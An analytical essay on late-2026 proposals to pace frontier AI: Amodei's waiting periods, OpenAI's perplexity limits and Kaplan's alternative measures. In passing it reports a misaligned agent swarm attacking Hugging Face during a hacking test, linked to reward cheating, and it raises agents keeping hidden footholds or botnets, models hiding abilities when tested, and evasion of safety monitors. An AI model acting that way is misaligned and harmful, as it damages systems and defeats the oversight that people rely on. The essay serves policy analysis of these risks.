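In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Amodei wrote that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, was starting to happen across the industry.

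The second was the July incident. Amodei thought an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Counting from September, that means between March and September 2027. Amodei extends a trend in capability and assumes that alignment does not improve. He gives no probability and does not explain how he chose the two dates. Cotra similarly expects that agents could soon maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company, but both drew on the same incident, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had started from different evidence.

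Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would have had no good use for the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to solve the alignment problems of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. This is close to Bostrom's safety windfall, except that Amodei thinks it has already begun, before anyone has built superintelligence.

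He then estimates that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. Like Bostrom's rates of safety progress, this is a judgement without published data behind it. But it provides a target. If the critical level would otherwise arrive between March and September 2027, pacing should delay it to between March 2028 and September 2029.

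In September Amodei proposed three steps towards this: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic committed to the first. Amodei left the speed limit for a second essay.

### What the November plan would restrict

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he wants AI's benefits, thinks it possible to build AI safely and does not want authoritarian states to build it first. The principles are:

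1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess each new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly an employee's access would check that safety practices work as the company describes.
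4. **A speed limit.** A new model would have to wait before it could help to improve later ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei would also let the government use a defined administrative process to block releases, training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. The fifth principle requires a measure of capability, the subject of OpenAI's proposal in the next section.

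The speed limit is the most original part. Its waiting period is meant to separate the two ends of what Amodei describes as a spectrum of recursive self-improvement. At one end, AI models help filter data or make chips run more efficiently, as they have for years. At the other, which he calls full recursive self-improvement, each model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding. AI cannot do this yet, but Amodei thinks it may be able to soon.

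Anthropic also adopted two measures of its own. The first is a shorter version of the wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The second is the training delay reported in Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). It applies to pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model. Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January.

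| Measure | Trigger | What stops | What can continue | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed legal wait | A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities | Use of that model to improve future frontier models | Its other uses, and AI research with older models | After 60 to 90 days at first; an agency could lengthen this substantially |
| Anthropic's wait | The end of training for a model that advances the frontier | Use of that model in research on improving capabilities | Its other uses, and AI research with older models | After 14 days |
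| Anthropic's training delay | The company's own decision | Pretraining of its next model | Other research and development | In January, after at least six weeks |

The two waits fit a mechanism-based forecast well. They start whenever a company trains a stronger model, so nobody has to predict a date, and they restrict the activity that would drive the acceleration. They address Amodei's first reason much better than his second. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of their hacking ability, not building their successors, so a waiting period would not have stopped them, though outside testers and embedded evaluators might have.

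The weak part of both waits is that they end after a set number of days, regardless of what anyone has learned about the model. Amodei doesn't say which tests or safety work should fill 60 to 90 days, though recent examples give some idea of what would fit. The investigators of the July incident spent six days at OpenAI. METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October, or 78 days, so it would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one. Anthropic spent more than nine months trying to determine whether a model had crossed its lower biological threshold, which is longer than either wait.

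The law's effect also depends on what counts as "significantly greater capabilities". If the law ignores small improvements, a company could make many of them and never have to wait. If every improvement starts a new wait, a company has a reason to combine them into fewer, larger jumps. That would be worse for safety testing, which works best when each model is only a little stronger than the last.

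### How a wait slows a feedback loop

A simple model shows why anyone would expect a delay of a few weeks to matter. Suppose the first generation of AI takes six months to build. It then helps to build the second, which takes 0.7 times as long, or 4.2 months. The third takes 2.9 months, and so on. The total time for all the generations, however many there are, is

6 + 6 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.7² + … = 6 / (1 − 0.7) = 20 months.

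Ten generations take 19.4 months. The tenth takes only a week.

Mathematicians call this kind of limit a finite-time singularity, and Sornette looks for such patterns in markets and materials before extreme events, which he calls dragon kings. In ordinary exponential growth, a quantity x grows in proportion to its size (dx/dt = kx) and never reaches infinity. A singularity arises when the relative growth rate also rises with x, as in dx/dt = kx^(1+δ) with δ above zero. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before, and the curve becomes vertical on a definite date. If every generation in the example is twice as capable as the last, capability rises in proportion to 1/(time left)^1.9.

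No real quantity becomes infinite, so something outside the equation, such as the supply of chips, must slow the growth before that date. But the approach can give a warning, because the doubling times shrink in a regular way. METR's doubling time has fallen from about seven months to 3.6 months, the sort of sign Sornette would look for. This alone is weak evidence, since a single change to a faster but steady rate would look much the same over so few doublings.

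If all work stops for a set waiting period after each generation, no generation can take less time than the wait. A company could then complete at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait, so the singularity disappears. A 14-day wait adds only 8% to the time the first generation takes, but it nearly triples the time by the tenth.

That calculation exaggerates the delay, because work that does not use the newest model would continue. The last column of the table assumes instead that researchers always use the best model that has finished its wait. Both columns include the wait after the tenth generation.

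| Wait after each generation | Ten generations, if all work stops during the wait | Ten generations, if work continues with older models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 months | 19.4 months |
| 14 days | 24.0 months | 21.1 months |
| 60 days | 39.1 months | 25.8 months |
| Three months | 49.4 months | 28.7 months |

The last wait does not affect when the tenth model exists. With that wait excluded and work continuing, 14-day waits delay the tenth model by about five weeks, 60-day waits by 4.4 months and three-month waits by 6.2 months.

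The forecasters at the AI Futures Project get similar results from a much more detailed model. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applying to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The second is delayed longer because the loop has had more time to speed up, so each wait holds up more progress. The close match with the table is partly luck, because six months and 0.7 are illustrative.

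Anthropic's training delay has much less effect in Lifland's model. Putting off pretraining by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues in the meantime, so the later training run can start with better methods.

None of these measures would gain close to the extra year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk. In the simple model, a delay of about a year requires a seven-month wait after every generation if work continues during each wait. The proposed agency could lengthen the wait to seven months, but Amodei doesn't relate the length of the wait to the time he wants to gain.

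Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a different form of pacing: a cap on the share of its computing power that a company can use to make models more capable. In their example, a company that uses 64% of its computing power this way would move most of that share to serving customers and to safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and think even that delay would probably be too short.

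A compute cap takes effect at once, while a waiting period has more effect as the loop of AI building AI speeds up. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps to be as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. They also consider a stricter rule, a freeze, under which companies could not use models above a set capability level for AI research at all.

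### Whether the loop has started

All these delays depend on the factor of 0.7. If it were 0.9, ten generations would take 39 months instead of 19. At 1, AI would help with research but progress would not speed up, and above 1 each generation would take longer than the last. Yudkowsky's three cases for self-improvement differ in the same way. Showing that progress will speed up therefore requires evidence that each generation makes the next one arrive sooner, not just that AI does a lot of research work.

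Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that a combined benchmark score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous 19 months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

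Other reasonable analyses gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. One possible reason for the lower figure is that earlier scores understated the abilities of Anthropic's models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

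*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This finding matters more for the forecast than the current speed of progress, but Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to check.

OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results were uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

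Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the rise may partly reflect a change in what they asked for. The uneven results also limit the overall gain. If AI did 46% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.9 times as fast, or only 1.3 times as fast if AI did 25%. In an earlier OpenAI report, from September, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had more computing power, so OpenAI could not say how much of the increase came from agents.

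Output figures are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, reports that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If progress has only doubled, most of that extra code did not speed it up.

Theoretical work is also inconclusive. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models better algorithms as the product of experiments that need computation. In that model, halving the growth of computation halves the growth of METR's time horizon, and software alone cannot cause a runaway. But that conclusion depends on an assumption the paper calls contestable. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* also considers the need for computation as an obstacle, along with diminishing returns and the need to retrain each model from scratch. It judges that any of these might prevent dramatic acceleration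 but none is decisive.

AI is very probably speeding up research at one leading company, though people still limit how fast that research goes. Whether the gains will compound is uncertain. Amodei's claim that recursive self-improvement is "starting to happen" fits this evidence, but the evidence doesn't support a firm date for full recursive self-improvement.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

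In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that their forecasts had barely changed and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues changed their minds in less than three months because of METR's report. They calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, while their most aggressive August model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. In the new forecast, they checked several methods against one another.

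| Method | When AI could replace the best human AI researchers |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extra research speed gained per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's data on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
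| Extrapolation of staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

Most of the dates fall in 2027, but the methods are not independent. METR's report was the biggest influence, and several methods rely on Anthropic's data about itself. The February date moves later when the forecasters require the full model to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is a wide range for something that might happen within 13 months.

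The forecasters deserve credit for changing their minds quickly and publishing how wrong the August model had been. But if one report can move a forecast this far, the next one can too, so legislators should not write a date from the forecast into law. Amodei's wait avoids that problem because it starts with a new model, but its length could follow the evidence more closely. For example, an agency could lengthen the wait when measured acceleration rose and shorten it when the acceleration turned out to have other causes.

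### Too short, or too convenient?

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations would take AI beyond human control. Six waits would then delay that point by at most 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each one. He compares frontier development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the driver to stop. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but after the November essay he changed this to 85.

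Lifland is more positive. He regards 14 days as a useful way to practise the technique and 60 to 90 days as a good first step, but wants a longer wait. This defence depends on having time to lengthen the wait. If the forecasts for 2027 are right, Anthropic may train only a few more generations of models before AI can do most of the research, so a wait that is extended gradually might not reach a useful length soon enough.

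Häggström also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait until competitors do the same. He thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. Amodei would presumably reply, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause alone, that less careful companies would then set the pace. A 60-day wait at one company would test that claim with a moderate sacrifice, while a 14-day wait is too short to reveal much.

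Other critics question the motive. When Anthropic raised the idea of a pause in June, Scientific American pointed out that the company had confidentially filed to go public only days before. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were jumping on a recursive self-improvement "hype train". Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning Amodei's November essay appeared, according to Parekh. Amodei had acknowledged in September that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation drew accusations of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself.

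A commercial motive is likely, but it doesn't show that the feedback loop is imaginary. Parts of the plan would also be odd choices for a company seeking protection. Amodei says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying the new rules should not shield a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The better test is whether outsiders can check the acceleration that supposedly justifies the rules. Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, which counts against the company on this test.

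The plan could still burden smaller firms, because risk assessments, licensed testers and embedded evaluators cost a company with modest revenue proportionately more. The effect of the wait depends on how the law defines "significantly greater capabilities". If the phrase means greater than the best existing model's, only the leader has to wait and its rivals can catch up. If it means greater than those of the company's own previous model, a firm that is behind waits as long as the leader and stays behind. Anthropic's version follows the first definition, since it covers only models that advance the frontier.

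If Anthropic releases a model during its 14-day waiting period, its commitment does not stop competitors from using that model for AI research, even though its own staff are not allowed to. elifland and romeo therefore distinguish a wait that applies only inside the company from one that also covers outside users. A law would probably need to cover outside users too, which is harder to enforce because customers do not have to reveal what they are working on.

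### China

A slowdown in the United States could help China catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the important American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than a research lead of a few months. As AI does more of the research, that computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments, so the United States could recover quickly from a delay. Parrack recognises that this argument would weaken if China pooled its computing power and American companies could not, or if export controls on chips failed.

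Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers train models on the outputs of American ones and could steal American methods, so slower American progress would leave them less to copy. The effect lasts only while China is behind and depends on American progress, and it weakens as Chinese companies do more of their own research.

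Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and he supports other ways of slowing China, including export controls. His view is plausible for the measures he proposes. The 14-day wait would cause a delay of about four weeks, which is small compared with a lead of a few months. The legal version would cause a delay of 3.5 to five months, which could use up most of that lead unless China also slowed down. The United States could maintain its lead through the year or two of delay that Amodei says would be most useful only if Parrack's advantage in computing power worked as described or there were an agreement with China.

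## Limits tied to perplexity: OpenAI's proposal of November 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. They would agree on perplexity limits that none of them would cross until people can understand and monitor AI better. Perplexity could serve as the measure of capability for Amodei's fifth principle, which Amodei set out eight days later.

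### How log-perplexity works

During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, giving a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss, depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next. For a text of n tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, and so on. Perplexity is e raised to this power. Lower is better for both, and developers calculate them on text that the model did not see in training.

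Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Its log-perplexity is (0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3 = 1.03. A better model gives the same tokens 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and scores (0.11 + 0.51 + 1.20) / 3 = 0.61. Most of the improvement comes from the third token, because the logarithm heavily penalises giving a low probability to a token that appears.

Small differences in log-perplexity add up over a long text. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens, as is usual, log-perplexities of 0.91 and 0.76 correspond to typical probabilities of 40% and 47% for the correct token. Over 100 tokens, the model at 0.76 assigns the actual text a probability about 3.3 million (e¹⁵) times as high as the model at 0.91 does.

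A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, by giving likely tokens short codes. Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, and thinks most other AI techniques only make use of the intelligence this produces. On that view, log-perplexity measures the source of a model's abilities rather than any one of them.

### Pachocki's values and the proposed limit

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models. It measured this on a fixed set of its own source code (Cotra and Denain, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The main values were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the best models since (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026).

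Pachocki links these values to abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation and became the basis of the first ChatGPT, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Later models reached expert level in cybersecurity, and one at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but says "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Developers may not be testing for them today. Pachocki also expects models in that range to be harder to audit and better at recognising when somebody is testing them.

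*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal in full. Developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. After that, the industry would set the next limit.

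By the first section's test, this proposal is based mainly on surprise. If loss fell half as fast, developers would reach the limit later, but the limit and the milestone would stay the same. Tests of specific dangerous abilities can find only what testers look for, so Pachocki wants a general measure that would also cover abilities nobody has thought of. Such a measure works only if loss is a good guide to when those abilities will appear.

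### What OpenAI left open

On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, placed the idea in a wider framework in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

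The measure does not fit this aim well. Pachocki's values compare models with one another, not with people, and nobody knows how far above human ability a model at 0.70 would be.

Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start. Pachocki expects new abilities in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, but he did not propose that range as a limit. Altman and Brockman did not give a number either, or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026), who writes about online learning, called their essay a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh but hard to refute at present, because a company could endorse both documents without changing its training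 plans.

### Will loss keep falling predictably?

The proposal relies on two forecasts. The first is that loss will fall along a predictable curve, so that companies can see a limit coming and prepare for it. For a given training method and dataset, this is among the best-supported forecasts in AI. Loss falls smoothly as computation increases, and OpenAI used this relationship to predict GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models.

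But that relationship doesn't give a date, because developers keep changing their methods, data and budgets. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's values over time and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Extrapolating the old trend from 0.90 at the beginning of 2026 would have put 0.76 more than six years away, but OpenAI reached it within the year.

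The table shows how long it would take to get from 0.76 to Pachocki's range. The middle row uses the average rate of the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 over about four years.

| Annual fall in log-perplexity | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 | Time from 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (before February 2026) | 33 months | 44 months |
| 0.058 (whole period) | 12 months | 17 months |
| 0.156 (since February 2026) | 4.6 months | 6.2 months |

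OpenAI also has an unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2, so some of this time may already have passed.

Which row is right depends on why the curve steepened. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and Brockman described a model of about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may have fixed its pretraining, applied the research it had accumulated and used computing power it already had. In that case the steep section is a one-off recovery, and progress should slow again. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but considers it the explanation to accept unless another proves better.

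Pachocki expects the opposite. According to Lorica's account of the post in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. His forecast is based on a mechanism, and nine months of steeper values cannot distinguish such a burst from a recovery. Anthropic's data provide a little more evidence. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an unreleased Anthropic model from November also shows a large drop in loss. A problem specific to OpenAI would not explain that drop, but one model is not enough to establish a trend.

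A limit on loss would still be useful despite the break in the curve, because it takes effect whenever a model reaches it. Developers can also measure loss throughout a training run, so they can avoid overshooting the limit. With a limit on a dangerous ability, they might overshoot between two tests. But the break makes it hard to know how much time there is to prepare. If the milestone is a new kind of monitor, its developers may have either three years or less than five months to build it before the limit stops training.

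### Does loss predict abilities?

The second forecast, that people can infer from a given loss which abilities to expect, is much weaker. Pachocki matched abilities to loss values after the models existed. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values.

*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) had already given a method for translating a model's loss into how long its writing could pass as human. The method implies that a scaled-up GPT able to write human-like scientific papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. Less than three years later, AI was producing groundbreaking mathematics. The comparison isn't exact, because a model can solve a research problem without being able to imitate a whole paper undetected. But the same gap makes the method hard to use in practice, since useful or dangerous abilities may appear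 long before the imitation is perfect.

The most direct evidence against the second forecast comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, who replied to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) accepts that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss leaves out what the model learns later through reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's scores for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

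| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is at least fairly capable, but a high loss is poor evidence that a model is safe, which is what a safety limit needs to establish.

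Loss can also be a misleading measure of the quality of a model's answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose one model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 80%. Its log-perplexity is 0.50. A second model is right 85% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 99%. Its log-perplexity is 0.70, which is worse, because the measure heavily penalizes confident errors.

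The 2026 acceleration raises another doubt, because OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two broader capability indices did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Log-perplexity measures one prediction at a time, while a model taking a benchmark can often write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. A model could therefore become much better at single predictions without an equal gain on longer problems. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

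Loss and capability are still related. Anthropic's November model had a much lower loss and a markedly higher capability score than the best model the company had released, and the earlier evidence that loss tracks ability when the training data stay the same still holds. But a developer that reached 0.70 would know only that its model was probably stronger than its previous one.

### How much a cap would slow progress

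If models can improve without a lower loss, a cap on loss slows development without stopping it. Ivanov estimated the size of that slowdown in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. The study covered 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted each model's score on the Epoch index to its release date and the log-perplexity of the underlying pretrained model.

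At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. Progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast as overall progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), so a cap could slow progress by about half at most.

Halving the rate of progress would still be useful. If a dangerous level of capability were 12 months away at the current rate, progress at 52% of that rate would put it 23 months away, with a range of 16 to 34 months across Ivanov's interval. Under the central estimate, the slowdown would add 11 months, just short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

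The real gain would probably be smaller. Under a cap, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, as Ivanov recognises. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models, and Kaplan's figures suggest that it may understate what they can do. OpenAI released o3 about 11 months after GPT-4o, and the score rose 22 points with no change in loss. That is 24 points a year, compared with 16.6 for Epoch's overall frontier trend. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate was about 15 points a year. The two versions of the index may differ in scale, and companies first applied reinforcement learning on a large scale in these years, a step they can't repeat. Even so, a cap in that period might have slowed the leading models' progress very little.

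Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version of the proposal in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably help build even more capable systems despite the cap.

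They also expect an overhang, because companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods that the cap would stop them from using. A rival could steal those methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit pretraining research too. They still support the simple version, because any delay gains time and a first standard could become stricter later.

Kaplan's objection about incentives, summarised by Lorica, is harder to answer with a stricter cap. A cap on pretraining would reward companies for getting more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Training for high scores can encourage the kind of cheating behind the Hugging Face attack. If a cap led to more of that training, models might become less trustworthy as well as more capable.

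### Comparing companies and preventing cheating

A common limit also requires measuring every model's perplexity on the same scale. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms of their token probabilities add up to 100 for each. If one model splits the passage into 110 tokens and the other into 130, their log-perplexities are 0.91 and 0.77. On OpenAI's scale, that is the difference between GPT-4 and a model doing groundbreaking mathematics.

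Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right about the adjustment, since Ivanov, for example, made the scores independent of how models split text. Mowshowitz questions whether OpenAI's own curve corrects for a change in how its models split text, which came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

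The choice of test data is harder to settle. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the curve's shape might be an artefact, because OpenAI tested its models on code and newer models train more on code. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much training data matter by training small models with the public methods and datasets of 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. They compared the results on benchmarks because they considered loss on a fixed dataset an unfair way to compare models trained on different data.

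Ivanov found that perplexities on web text, code and miscellaneous data correlated strongly, and that the choice among them hardly changed the 52% estimate. This makes Ord's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's small private dataset. An independent body could test every company's models on the same new text, which Larsen and colleagues think would be fairly easy.

Deliberate cheating would be harder to prevent. A model that gives zero probability to even one token in the test has an infinite log-perplexity. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that immediately, but a developer could cheat less obviously. If a model scoring 0.76 gave a probability of one in a million to just 1% of the tokens, its score would rise to about 0.89, nearly GPT-4's level. Auditors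 would have to inspect the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to reveal its abilities. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought companies could easily raise perplexity without losing abilities they cared about. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures would be easier to game.

Mowshowitz thinks perplexity misses "at least half the picture" and is hard to compare between companies, but is still a good candidate to be one of several measures. Pachocki had named both weaknesses, and the phrase "and other measurements" allows for measures that address them. On 30 November Mowshowitz also called on Anthropic and Google to publish their figures or explain why the measure was a poor one. Kaplan's reply four days later did both for Anthropic. Because Anthropic and OpenAI test their models on different data, the curve in his reply shows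 only how fast Anthropic's loss has fallen.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over training computation as the basis for a limit, because it also reflects improvements in algorithms and data. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far fewer, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. A cap at that level would not have restricted those models.

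### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures and, as Faisal reports, proposed three to replace a single cap on loss. The first is a capability score, such as the Epoch index, taken after all training ends. The second is a direct test of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and the third is an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside each company would check the results for models that outsiders cannot use.

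These measures are closer to the dangers people want to prevent. The test of monitors is also a natural counterpart to Pachocki's milestone, because it would show whether people can still see what a model is doing. But each measure has a problem that perplexity was meant to avoid. Benchmarks become less informative over time, while loss has remained informative, as Lorica notes. A model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic varied too widely to set a precise trigger.

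Combining the measures would cover some of the gaps. GPT-4.5 and o3 would both have triggered a rule that stopped development at a log-perplexity of 0.88 or a capability score of 145, whichever came first. Neither caused a catastrophe, so the rule would have stopped development too early. Companies choosing the first real limit will have the same problem, because they have plenty of data on models that proved safe enough to release but none on the log-perplexity at which people lose control.
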